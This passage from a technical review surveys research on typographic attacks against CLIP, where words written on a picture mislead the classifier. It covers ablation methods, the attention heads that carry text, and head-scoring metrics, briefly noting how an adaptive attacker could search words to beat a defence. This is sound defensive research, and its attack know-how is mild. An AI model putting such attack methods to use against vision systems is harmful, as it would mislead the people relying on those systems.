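Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can harm the model's output. The replacement deletes the information that the component carried about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Later layers may then treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training.

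Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Suppose one entry of a head's output is always close to 10, and is 12 for a photograph with the word "goose" in it. Later layers have learned to work with values near 10, so a zero may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the word. Zero is a more natural choice for the latents in Dreyer and colleagues' autoencoders, since most latents are zero for any one picture.

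Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many pictures. In this example, that changes the entry by 2 instead of 12. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, this deletes only the information that varies across those pictures and preserves what they share. The choice of pictures therefore affects what is removed. Averaging over pictures that all contain text would remove the particular word but might preserve the signal that text is present, while averaging over pictures without text would remove both.

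Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output for another picture chosen at random, and averages the results over many such pictures. Each replacement is a value the component actually produces, whereas an average output may lie between the values that occur in practice. *The Hydra Effect* distinguishes mean ablation, which uses the average activation, from resampling, which averages the effects of many activations. But each replacement also carries information about the other picture. If that picture is a photograph with the word "pizza", the classifier may switch from "goose" to "pizza", and the experimenter would learn little about whether the head had been suppressing "cat".

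Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the single constant that does the least damage on average. The constant is the same for every input, so it contains no information about any of them. Any additional damage from another method that also ignores the input must therefore come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, with sentences that require it to name the correct one of two people. For comparison, they replaced each component's output with its output for the same sentence with different names, much as an experimenter would use the output for a picture's blank-note partner.

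| Replacement | Rank correlation with the matched sentence | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation therefore came from misleading the later layers, as did about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently than using matched sentences did. These figures come from a single language task, so they can't be applied to CLIP, but they show how large the problem can be.

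Replacing a head's output with zeros can disrupt everything after it. An experimenter who ranks heads by how much accuracy falls without them may therefore rank a head highly only because of this disruption. This is less of a concern for the typographic edit by Shah and colleagues, although they used zeros, because general damage to the network would also have lowered accuracy on the clean pictures, which did not fall.

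For typographic attacks, the blank-note picture is a good source of replacement values because it matches the attacked picture patch by patch. Using its values keeps the model close to what it normally computes and changes only the effects of the lettering. For an adversarial perturbation, the unperturbed picture can serve the same purpose. Where no matching picture exists, repeating the experiment with a different replacement is a useful check. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, first used zeros, then repeated its main experiments with mean ablation as such a check.

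## Which internal parts carry written words into the prediction?

Researchers looking for the parts of CLIP that process written words began with single neurons. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes one that responds both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that dollar signs on a photograph of a poodle activated another neuron, which responds to money, and that CLIP then labelled the dog a piggy bank. OpenAI linked typographic attacks to the way such neurons respond to a concept in both pictures and text.

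A neuron of this kind responds to both the written word and the object, but it doesn't show how information about the word reaches it. The neurons also come from RN50x4, a ResNet, so they don't show which attention heads serve the same function in a vision transformer.

### Reading and seeing in the final embedding

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) tested whether reading can be separated from seeing, using a ViT-B/32. They first used only the image encoder to match photographs to class names rendered as images of black-and-white text. It chose the right word for 15.6% of photographs from 365 types of scene and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.3% and 0.1% by chance. The encoder therefore places an image of the word "playground" somewhat near pictures of playgrounds.

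The next experiment used 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters. Given an image of one string, CLIP found the matching text among all 20,000 in 61.8% of cases, compared with 76.4% for real words. A random string has no meaning that could link the image to the text, so the image embedding must contain information about the spelling.

They then looked for the directions of the embedding that hold this information. They trained a matrix W with k rows and 512 columns, and compared images and texts after multiplying both by it:

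$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{t}) = \cos(W\mathbf{x},\,W\mathbf{t}), \qquad \text{with the penalty } \|I - WW^{T}\|$$

The penalty keeps the rows of W at right angles to each other, so W selects some directions of the embedding and discards the rest. One version, "learn to spell", draws the embedding of a picture with a word on it towards that word. The other, "forget to spell", draws it towards the same picture without the word. Half of the training strings were nonsense. The final models had these accuracies, in per cent:

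| Task | Original CLIP | Learn to spell (k = 64) | Forget to spell (k = 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify ImageNet photographs | 56.72 | 0.19 | 50.37 |
| Classify them with a word added | 33.04 | 0.13 | 40.62 |
| Match an image of a real word to its text | 76.27 | 91.89 | 1.39 |
| Match an image of a nonsense string to its text | 61.88 | 88.15 | 0.09 |

One projection, which uses 64 of the 512 dimensions, makes the model better at reading than before but hardly able to recognise objects. The other, "forget to spell", almost eliminates reading and keeps most of the object recognition. On 180 photographs of 20 objects with eight attack words, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%, although its training had used only typed words. Shah and colleagues appear to have later tested their edit with COAR on the same 180 photographs.

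The separation is incomplete, since the "forget to spell" projection lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 6.35 points. Some directions apparently encode both spelling and visual content, which is consistent with the neurons that respond to both a thing and its written name. Because the projection acts on the final embedding, it shows that spelling has largely its own directions there, but not which attention heads wrote it into them.

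### Where the word appears in the class token

In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the written word to individual attention heads. In a revised version of the paper, they call the method Dyslexify. They studied five sizes of OpenCLIP, an openly available family of CLIP models, from ViT-B with 144 heads to ViT-bigG with 576.

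Hufe and colleagues began by training two linear probes on the class token after each layer, one to predict the object in the picture and another to predict the word typed on it. If a probe succeeds, the class token at that layer contains the information in an accessible form. The training pictures came from ImageNet-100-Typo, which they made from 100 ImageNet classes by typing the name of a random other class at a random position in each picture.

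The object probes became gradually more accurate from layer to layer. The word probes were inaccurate throughout the first half of the network, then improved abruptly in the second half and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in all five models. A probe can therefore identify the written word almost perfectly from the final class token, even in pictures that the model classifies correctly.

Attention layers raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP blocks tended to lower it. Hufe and colleagues also counted the principal components needed to account for 95% of the variation in the class token. In ViT-B, the count rose after most attention layers and fell after most MLP blocks, especially in layers 3 to 7, so they suggest that MLP blocks compress or discard information. They therefore searched only among attention heads. This is reasonable for the step that moves the word into the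 class token, since MLP blocks do not move information between tokens. But MLP blocks may still help turn strokes into letters within the patch tokens.

The probes examined only the class token, so the network may have recognised the word much earlier than the late jump and kept it in the patch tokens until a head copied it across. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It traced circuits for typographic attacks in a vision transformer and adjusted their activity. This reduced the attack success rate from about 39% for both large and small text to 2.8% for large text and 1.6% for small text. Interventions limited to early layers also reduced the success rate, which suggests that identifiable pathways for the word exist well before it appears in the class token.

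### The Typographic Attention Score

To find the heads that copy the word, Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs with little or no text of their own and typed text at the bottom centre of each. Because the text is always in the same place, the same patches contain it in every picture. The Typographic Attention Score of a head is the share of its attention to patches that falls on the text:

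$$T_{l,h} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_{i\in \text{text}} a_i(x)}{\sum_{i} a_i(x)}$$

where aᵢ(x) is the weight with which the head copies patch i into the class token for picture x, and both inner sums leave out the weight on the class token itself. (The formula as printed in the paper divides each weight by itself, which must be a slip. The ratio above matches the description and the reported values.)

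A head that attended equally to all patches would score 0.214, the share of the picture that the text region covers. In ViT-B, the average score was 0.269, with a standard deviation of 0.146, so most heads do not favour the text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored up to three times the average. The word probes began to improve only after the first of these heads.

Because the text's position was fixed, a head that always attends to the bottom of a picture would also score highly. Hufe and colleagues largely ruled this out for the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, head 5 of layer 6, by measuring how much of its attention went to patches instead of the class token. The share was higher for ImageNet-100-Typo, where the text can be anywhere, than for the original pictures. The original pictures formed two groups, and the group with high values contained watermarks and copyright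 notices. Used as a text detector, this measure had an area under the ROC curve of 0.887, so a picture with a typed word scored higher than an original one about 89% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because some of the originals also contain text.

The score uses only attention weights, which do not indicate what a head copies from the patches it attends to. The score can be used to pick candidate heads, but the ablation is needed to test whether they affect the prediction.

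### Building the circuit

The search for a typographic circuit is greedy, meaning that it adds one head at a time and never reconsiders the whole set. It works as follows:

1. Rank all heads by their Typographic Attention Score.
2. Switch off the highest-ranked head that remains, in addition to those already off.
3. Measure accuracy on ordinary pictures without added text.
4. Keep the head in the circuit if total accuracy has fallen by less than one percentage point, and otherwise leave it out.

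Switching off a head means zeroing its contribution to the class token while leaving its contributions to the patch tokens unchanged. For step 3, Hufe and colleagues used a class-balanced 5% subset of the ImageNet-100 training images.

In the original version, the search ended at the first head that failed the test, which gave circuits of 6 heads for ViT-B, 13 for ViT-L and 59 for ViT-bigG. The revised version lets the search skip a limited number of failing heads, and the circuits have 8, 29 and 26 heads respectively. The largest share of heads is 10.1%, in ViT-L.

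These numbers depend on the stopping rule and the one-point limit, so they don't measure how many heads carry written words into the prediction. In ViT-bigG, accuracy on real attack photographs was 72.6% with 59 heads switched off and 72.9% with 26 switched off, so many of the 59 probably contributed little.

### Moving attention away from the patches

Better accuracy after an ablation could have causes other than the loss of the word. Hufe and colleagues therefore also varied how much the circuit's heads draw from the patches. If α is the weight that the class token gives itself, and aᵢ is the original weight of patch i, the new weights are

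$$a'_{\text{class}} = \alpha, \qquad a'_i = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to a note, 0.2 to the other patches and 0.2 to the class token. With α = 0.9, the note receives 0.075 and the other patches 0.025. The note still receives three times as much attention as the other patches, but the head copies much less from either.

Hufe and colleagues increased α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The higher α was, the lower the probability of the written word and the higher that of the object. Lowering α made the attack more effective. (A figure caption in the paper defines α the other way round, but the formula and the main text agree on this direction.)

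The test works in both directions, which makes it stronger than an ablation alone. The heads also seem to make a similar adjustment when a picture contains no text, since they then give most of their attention to the class token, which serves as a sink for unneeded attention. A high α therefore puts a head close to its normal state for a picture without text, whereas setting its output to zero may give later layers a value they never otherwise receive. However, α scales the contribution of every patch, not just those with text, so taking attention only from the text patches would isolate the word's effect better.

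### Accuracy by model size

Hufe and colleagues tested the edited models on three sets of real photographs with words on sticky notes: RTA-100 (1,000 photographs, from Azuma and Matsui), a set of 180 from Materzyńska and colleagues, and PAINT (110, from another research group). They also tested the models on ImageNet-100-Typo, which uses typed words. The table shows accuracy after the edit in per cent, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

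| Model | Heads switched off | RTA-100 | Materzyńska | PAINT | Typed words | No added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 68.3 (+12.0) | 85.0 (+31.1) | 72.7 (+14.6) | 66.8 (+19.9) | 75.0 (+0.6) |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 71.0 (+16.6) | 60.6 (+10.0) | 76.4 (+14.6) | 72.2 (+20.3) | 79.5 (−0.2) |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 68.3 (+15.2) | 72.2 (+26.7) | 70.9 (+21.8) | 75.3 (+21.3) | 83.4 (−0.3) |
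| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 62.0 (+12.0) | 67.2 (+9.4) | 71.8 (+16.4) | 68.8 (+22.1) | 82.6 (−0.7) |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 72.9 (+11.9) | 68.3 (+20.0) | 69.1 (+21.8) | 78.6 (+16.7) | 84.7 (−0.3) |

The edit helped every model on every set, with no clear trend by size. The gains vary most on the 180 pictures, from 9 to 31 points. Those pictures show only 20 objects, so a model that has trouble with two or three of them can get many pictures wrong, which makes the large sets a better guide.

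The losses in the last column are small by design, because the search allowed a loss of at most one point on ImageNet-100. It set no limit for other datasets, and ViT-L lost 1.74 points on photographs of aircraft types and 1.17 on photographs of food. Part of the aircraft loss may come from recognizing text less well, since aircraft often have an airline's name or a model number painted on them, but this is a guess.

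### A medical classifier

Hufe and colleagues repeated the procedure on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L for photographs of skin lesions. They typed misleading labels into the pictures and chose the heads with the help of ISIC2019, a collection of lesions to be classified as benign or malignant. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Dataset | No text, original | No text, edited | Typed label, original | Typed label, edited |
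|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.80 | 77.47 | 55.19 | 70.92 |
| Melanoma | 84.10 | 84.40 | 62.10 | 81.40 |
| BCN20k | 31.99 | 32.49 | 19.65 | 26.46 |
| HAM10k | 35.66 | 40.20 | 19.48 | 24.42 |

On the melanoma set, the typed label lowered accuracy by 22 points, and the edit restored more than 19. The recovery on HAM10k was much weaker. The edit also raised HAM10k accuracy by 4.5 points when no label was typed, so the heads were somewhat reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures. The heads were chosen on ISIC2019, which includes images from HAM10k and BCN20k, so tests on those datasets are not fully independent. All the attacks are also synthetic. They show that a specialised medical model can inherit the weakness, but a misleading diagnosis would rarely be typed onto a lesion photograph by accident.

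The probes for written words did better in a related X-ray model than in the lesion model. Hufe and colleagues suggest this is because X-rays often carry markers such as an "R" for the right side. Reading these markers can be useful, so removing the model's ability to read them might do harm.

### Suppressing latents of a sparse autoencoder

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, intervened on learned latents instead of heads. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 latents on the residual stream of ViT-B/32. To find the ones for text, they compared each latent's average activation on ImageNet-100 pictures with and without a typed word. If fⱼ is the activation of latent j, the selection is

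$$F = \{\,j \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[f_j] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{no text}}[f_j] + \tau\,\}$$

with τ = 1. They then added any latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected, in case the first step had missed some. This gave 495 latents, about 1% of the total.

Setting all 495 selected latents to zero at the last layer raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT, and from 54% to 79% on Materzyńska and colleagues' images. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The images that most strongly activate these latents contain text, whereas single neurons in the original network respond to a mixture of things.

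The selection is more direct than one based on attention because it compares activations with and without a word. But the pictures without text have no blank label, so a latent that responds to any sharp-edged overlay could be mistaken for one that responds to text. The SCAM photographs would avoid this problem. Joseph and colleagues made this intervention only at the last layer, so it does not locate the route from written words to the prediction. In their experiments on faces and birds, suppression generally worked best before the last layer, but they did not repeat that comparison for typographic attacks.

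### Random directions and the content of patches

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, returned to attention heads with a score that also takes account of what a head copies. They choose a direction **u** and measure how far a head's output for the class token points along it. With attention weights aⱼ and value vectors **v**ⱼ, this is

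$$F(\mathbf{u}) = \sum_j a_j V_j, \qquad V_j = \mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{u}$$

Next, they calculate how F changes if the raw attention score sⱼ of one patch rises slightly. The softmax then increases that patch's weight and reduces all the others in proportion, which gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(V_j - F)$$

A patch gets a positive score only if it receives attention and has more of **u** than the head's current output. Suppose F is 2 and two patches each have an attention weight of 0.3. A patch of lettering with V = 5 gets 0.3 × (5 − 2) = 0.9, while a patch of background with V = 2 gets 0.3 × (2 − 2) = 0.

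Liu and colleagues set negative values to zero, average the rest over the patches with text and separately over the other patches, and compute

$$\mathrm{nTAS} = \frac{M_{\text{text}}}{M_{\text{text}} + M_{\text{other}}}$$

where M stands for these averages. A score of 0.5 means that text and other patches matter equally, whatever the size of the text.

The directions **u** are random. Training a sparse autoencoder would find meaningful directions but needs much more data and computation. Liu and colleagues argue that, among enough random directions, at least one will align well enough with written words to pick out the text patches, and that this is more likely in the small output space of a single head than in the whole residual stream. But the final score is an average over all the sampled directions, not the score of the best one. The method may work because the value vectors of text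 patches stand out in most directions, so it may not need to find one for "text". Averaging is also why the scores vary less between runs as the number of samples grows.

The method needs pictures with text at a known position, but no class labels. It processed 1,280 pictures in under a minute for each model. Within each layer, it selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above the average. Such a relative threshold will tend to select some heads in every layer, even one where no head reads. Liu and colleagues then let the selected heads attend only to the class token, which is the intervention above with α = 1. The results in per cent include how often the model chose the written word:

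| Model | RTA-100, right object | RTA-100, written word | Change without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.3 → 68.7 | 30.8 → 12.6 | −0.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.6 → 68.9 | 39.0 → 21.2 | −0.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4 → 76.2 | 42.0 → 14.4 | −0.9 |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.3 → 68.8 | 45.8 → 23.4 | −0.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.0 → 75.7 | 32.5 → 15.3 | −0.7 |

The written word still determined the prediction in 13 to 23% of pictures. When the threshold was varied on ViT-H/14, four heads were enough to raise accuracy to 66.5% and 15 heads raised it to 76.3%, but 24 heads gave only 75.9%. A small number of heads therefore accounts for much of the effect, at least in this model. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses the same score and reports gains of up to 46.9 points.

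Liu and colleagues searched only the last 20% of the layers, which is two or three of the twelve in ViT-B/16, so they never considered the head with the highest Typographic Attention Score, which is in layer 6. Yet their selection raised ViT-B's accuracy on RTA-100 by about as much as Hufe and colleagues' circuit did. The typographic circuit is therefore not a unique set of heads. The word may enter the class token at several depths, or later heads may copy it again, and blocking enough of these transfers protects the prediction.

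### Chatbots that accept images

Many chatbots pass all the image encoder's patch tokens to a language model, not just a class token. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that their edit may help less in these chatbots, because the written word remains in the patch tokens.

Liu and colleagues tried their method on seven such models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3 families. These models have no class token, so the researchers scored heads by what they write to the token in the top left corner, assuming that it has taken over a similar role. They then set the selected heads' entire output to zero. On multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text, average accuracy rose by between 0.01 and 1.73 points. Gemma3-4B improved most, from 44.35% to 46.07%, and InternVL3.5-14B barely changed. On pictures without misleading text, accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points.

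The abstract calls these gains "substantial", but they are about a tenth of those for the zero-shot classifiers. The effect may be small because the patch tokens already contain the word before the last fifth of the encoder, because the corner token is a poor substitute for a class token, or because the language model reads the text from patches that the selected heads never affected. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

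### What a successful ablation proves

If switching off a set of heads restores the right answer, the word needed that set to mislead the model. How much of the word's effect passed through it can be estimated from another of Hufe and colleagues' experiments. They ran a text detector on ImageNet-100-Typo and blurred whatever it found, so that hardly any legible word remained. Accuracy in per cent was:

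| Model | Typed word | Heads off | Text blurred | Both | Heads' share of the blurring gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.94 | 66.84 | 68.52 | 67.86 | 92% |
| ViT-L | 51.90 | 72.22 | 75.12 | 74.30 | 88% |
| ViT-H | 54.08 | 75.34 | 79.98 | 80.00 | 82% |
| ViT-G | 46.70 | 68.76 | 79.56 | 78.48 | 67% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.90 | 78.64 | 80.84 | 80.52 | 88% |

The last column divides the gain from switching off the heads by the gain from blurring. This ratio is approximate because the detector can miss text and the blur also hides part of the picture. But it suggests that most of the harm done by a typed word passes through at most a tenth of the heads, though in ViT-G a third of it does not.

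The column for both measures together shows that once the text is blurred, switching off the heads changes accuracy by about one point or less, mostly downwards. Removing the heads therefore helps by reducing the written word's influence, rather than by making the network a better classifier in general.

The heads may also have other functions. The search selected only heads that could be removed with little loss on ImageNet-100, so the small loss there follows from the selection. A head might also respond to logos, stripes or fine texture, and a test with 100 broad classes could easily miss that. The losses on aircraft and food suggest that some of the heads in ViT-L have other uses, or that reading text helps with ordinary pictures more often than ImageNet results show.

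It is also unclear how well the edit would hold up against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions on the edited model and keep those that work, much as Goh and colleagues searched for effective words in 2021. Hufe and colleagues consider such a test infeasible because an attacker cannot compute derivatives through the choice of a word, but this kind of search does not need derivatives.

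### The loss of reading ability

The circuit carries both misleading and helpful words, so an edited model should read less well. Hufe and colleagues measured this on IIIT5K, a set of photographs of single words cropped from real scenes. The model had to choose the right word from a short or a longer list of candidates. Accuracy fell by 8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the list. ViT-bigG dropped from about 75% to 54% with the short list, and ViT-L from about 36% to 15% with the longer one. Hufe and colleagues conclude that the edited models are unsuitable for tasks where reading is useful, such as telling products apart by their labels.

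These losses confirm that the heads carry words in general, not just those planted by an attacker. But the edited models can still read to some extent, whereas "forget to spell" reduced the recognition of real words from 76% to about 1% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by more than 6 points. The tests and models differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that other heads still add spelling information to the edited models' final embedding.

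## Do component scores find the heads whose removal matters?

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) chose which heads to switch off by ranking them on the share of their attention that falls on text. A head can rank highly and still have little effect on the answer, because attention weights leave out what the head copies. Research on language models gives further reason for caution about attention weights. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith, also in 2019, found that removing tokens with high attention often changed little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes made the model fail.

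In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues compared several head scores with the measured effect of suppressing each head. They had scored heads with random directions in an earlier paper. This time they also trained a dictionary of latents for every head and calculated two scores from it.

### Measured effects as ground truth

Liu and colleagues suppressed one late head at a time on pictures with a planted word. The class token then attends only to itself in that head, so the head copies nothing from the patches. The measured effect of head h is

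$$e_h = \mathrm{Acc}(h\ \text{suppressed}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{intact})$$

where Acc is the share of pictures for which the model names the right object. A useful score should put the heads in the same order as these effects, and the Spearman rank correlation measures how closely it does so.

These effects come from the model itself, but they can miss heads that matter. Suppose "goose" beats "cat" by 3, and suppressing a head cuts the lead to 1. The answer is still "goose", so this picture adds nothing to the head's measured effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes an extreme case in GPT-2 small, a language model. The model got every sum in a test wrong, so its accuracy could not fall, but the log-probability of the correct answer could. CLIP is right on about 55% of attacked pictures, so its accuracy can move in both directions, but the gap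 between the two labels' scores would register smaller effects.

Testing heads one at a time also misses redundant heads, such as two that carry the same word. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026), a study of video transformers, instead ablates a random quarter of a model's 384 heads together and repeats this 3,000 times. A head's importance is the average drop in performance over the roughly 750 trials in which it is ablated.

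Ablation can also be implemented incorrectly. Huang found code that zeroed a slice of an attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together. The resulting effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the attention weights, before the layer mixes its heads.

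Noise in the ablation ranking also limits how closely any component score can match it. In GPT-2, Huang's corrected ablation ranked the 144 heads almost identically on two separate sets of examples, with a correlation of 0.974. A similar check on CLIP's heads would show how high a correlation any score could reach with their ablation ranking.

### A dictionary for each head

A sparse autoencoder trained on a whole attention layer can build one latent out of several heads, which makes it hard to assign the latent to any of them. Liu and colleagues therefore gave each head its own encoder. If **x**ᵢ is the output of head i and Wᵢ is its encoder, the dictionary computes

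$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\big([W_1\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,W_H\mathbf{x}_H] + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{o}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The square brackets concatenate the vectors, and σ keeps the 128 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between **ô** and **o**, the vector that the whole attention layer adds to the residual stream. This network is a transcoder because it predicts a later quantity instead of reproducing its input.

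Each head has 16 times as many latents as its output has entries, so a head with 64 output entries has 1,024 latents. Training used ImageNet images without labels, and only the last fifth of the layers have a dictionary.

### The Clarity Score

The Clarity Score measures how similar the pictures that activate a latent are to each other. For latent c, Liu and colleagues take the N pictures that activate it most and average the cosine similarities between their CLIP embeddings:

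$$\mathrm{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j)$$

A latent that responds to Siamese cats has a high score, while one that responds to lettering such as "Tamron" has a low score because the pictures are otherwise unrelated. In layer 10 of ViT-B/16, one such text latent scores 0.23, and an object latent in a different head scores 0.70.

A head's score is the average score of its latents. Liu and colleagues treat a head as lexical, meaning it mostly processes text, if its score is more than one standard deviation below the average of its layer. This requires no class labels or pictures with added text. However, a low score only shows that the pictures differ. A latent for stripes might also score low, because it could bring together unrelated pictures.

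### The normalised Text Attribution Score

The normalised Text Attribution Score (nTAS) measures whether a latent's activation comes from the text patches. It is the score from Liu and colleagues' earlier paper, with the latent's learned encoder vector in place of a random direction. A token's gradient is again its attention weight times (g − b), where g is the alignment of the token's value vector with the latent and b is the attention-weighted average of g across tokens.

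The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this differs from an attention score. The class token attends to itself, one text patch and one object patch, and two latents have different alignments g with the value vectors.

| | Class token | Text patch | Object patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Latent A, alignment | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Latent A, gradient | −0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
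| Latent B, alignment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Latent B, gradient | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.16 |

For latent A, b is 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the text patch has a gradient of 0.3 × (2 − 0.8) = 0.36. The nTAS is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.9. For latent B, b is 0.2 and the text patch has a negative gradient, so the nTAS is 0. In both cases, the text patch receives 0.3 of the 0.5 attention that goes to patches, so the attention share on text is 0.6. Attention alone therefore can't distinguish a head that copies the word from one that attends to the word but copies nothing relevant.

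To make the images used to score heads, Liu and colleagues shrink each image by a fifth along one side and print a word in the freed strip, which is placed at random at the top, bottom, left or right. This removes the advantage that a head always attending to the bottom of the image had in Hufe and colleagues' test, where the text position was fixed.

Liu and colleagues describe nTAS as causal, but it uses the derivative of the latent, not of the answer. Neither class name appears in the formula, so a latent can have an nTAS of 1 and still contribute nothing to the gap between "goose" and "cat". Their example heatmaps have a similar limit. In two heads of ViT-B/16, attention spread to distracting areas while the attribution stayed on the text. This shows that the attribution is better localised, but only the measured effects can show whether it identifies the heads that matter.

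### Correlation with the measured effects

The table compares five ways of ranking heads. A monolithic dictionary encodes all the heads of a layer together, with the same number of latents. Each latent counts towards the head that contributes most to it. The gradient ratio uses no dictionary and ranks heads by how much of their gradient attribution falls on text. The last two columns give the percentage-point gain in accuracy on attacked pictures from suppressing all the heads that a method selects.

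| Ranking | Correlation, ViT-B/16 | Correlation, ViT-H/14 | Group gain, ViT-B/16 | Group gain, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, separate dictionaries | 0.712 | 0.404 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Clarity, monolithic dictionary | 0.494 | 0.116 | not tested | not tested |
| nTAS, separate dictionaries | 0.569 | 0.350 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| nTAS, monolithic dictionary | 0.576 | 0.340 | 14.4 | 17.6 |
| Gradient ratio, no dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 | not tested | not tested |

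In ViT-B/16, the quarter of heads with the best Clarity Scores included 83% of the quarter with the largest measured effects. In ViT-H/14, it included only 46%. A random ranking would average 25%.

Small differences between the scores mean little for ViT-B/16 because the ranking seems to cover only the 24 heads in its last two layers. With so few heads, a measured correlation of 0.712 could plausibly reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

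A better ranking of single heads also doesn't guarantee a better group of heads to suppress. For ViT-H/14, the monolithic version of nTAS had a lower correlation than Clarity but a larger group gain. Redundant heads could produce this pattern, because suppressing them together can help even if suppressing each one alone does not.

The table has no row for the Typographic Attention Score. Liu and colleagues argue that Hufe and colleagues' ranking "may operate on correlation rather than causality", and the example with two latents shows how attention could mislead. But Liu and colleagues never compare attention with the measured effects, so we don't know how much worse a guide it is. The comparison would be easy, since it needs only the attention shares of the same heads.

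### Is a dictionary needed?

A dictionary appears unnecessary for ranking heads by attribution. The plain gradient ratio had a higher correlation than nTAS on both models and practically matched the Clarity Score on ViT-H/14. Liu and colleagues accept in their appendix that rankings without a dictionary are as good if defence is the only aim. This weakens the main text's argument, which uses the comparison of equal-sized dictionaries as the main evidence for analysing each head separately. That comparison supports separate dictionaries for the Clarity Score but not for nTAS.

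The results with random directions point the same way. Suppressing the heads that they select gave an average accuracy of 71.7% on RTA-100 over five models, compared with 70.8% for nTAS with trained dictionaries. Liu and colleagues' earlier paper also estimates how many random directions are necessary. If a single direction isolates the lettering with probability p, the number K that includes at least one such direction with probability P is

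$$K \geq \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For example, if p is 1%, 299 directions give a 95% chance of success.

A dictionary is still useful because the Clarity Score can't be computed without latents, and it is the only score in the table that requires no pictures with added text. The Clarity Score also benefits from separate encoders. In the monolithic dictionary, the most important head for a latent supplied only 10 to 14% of the latent's energy, compared with the 6 to 8% expected by chance, so assigning the latent to that head was almost arbitrary. However, separate encoders left more of the variance unexplained in ViT-B/16, at 8.8 to 12.0% compared with 6.8 to 9.4% for the monolithic dictionary.

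Individual latents also locate text within a picture better than an average direction does. When Liu and colleagues tried to detect text patches with one average "text" direction per head, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.37 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. With individual latents, it was between 0.74 and 0.92. They say this is because the latents respond to particular words, so averaging them removes most of the signal.

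### Scrambled letters and blank borders

nTAS detects the look of writing rather than its meaning. To find out what the score responds to, Liu and colleagues replaced the printed words with scrambled letter shapes, a texture, a solid rectangle or a blank border of the same size. Scrambled shapes produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.978) and a similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.794). Scores from scrambled shapes also predicted the measured effects slightly better (0.622 and 0.385) than scores from real words did (0.569 and 0.350).

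The correlation with the measured effects fell to 0.175 or less in ViT-H/14 when the shapes had no writing, so lettering was essential in that model. In ViT-B/16, solid and blank borders still gave a correlation of about 0.55, nearly as high as real words did. A high nTAS in this smaller model may identify heads that respond to anything added at the edge of a picture. Calling one of its heads lexical therefore requires a comparison with a blank strip, just as a heatmap requires a comparison with a blank note.

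### Repeated words and the Clarity Score

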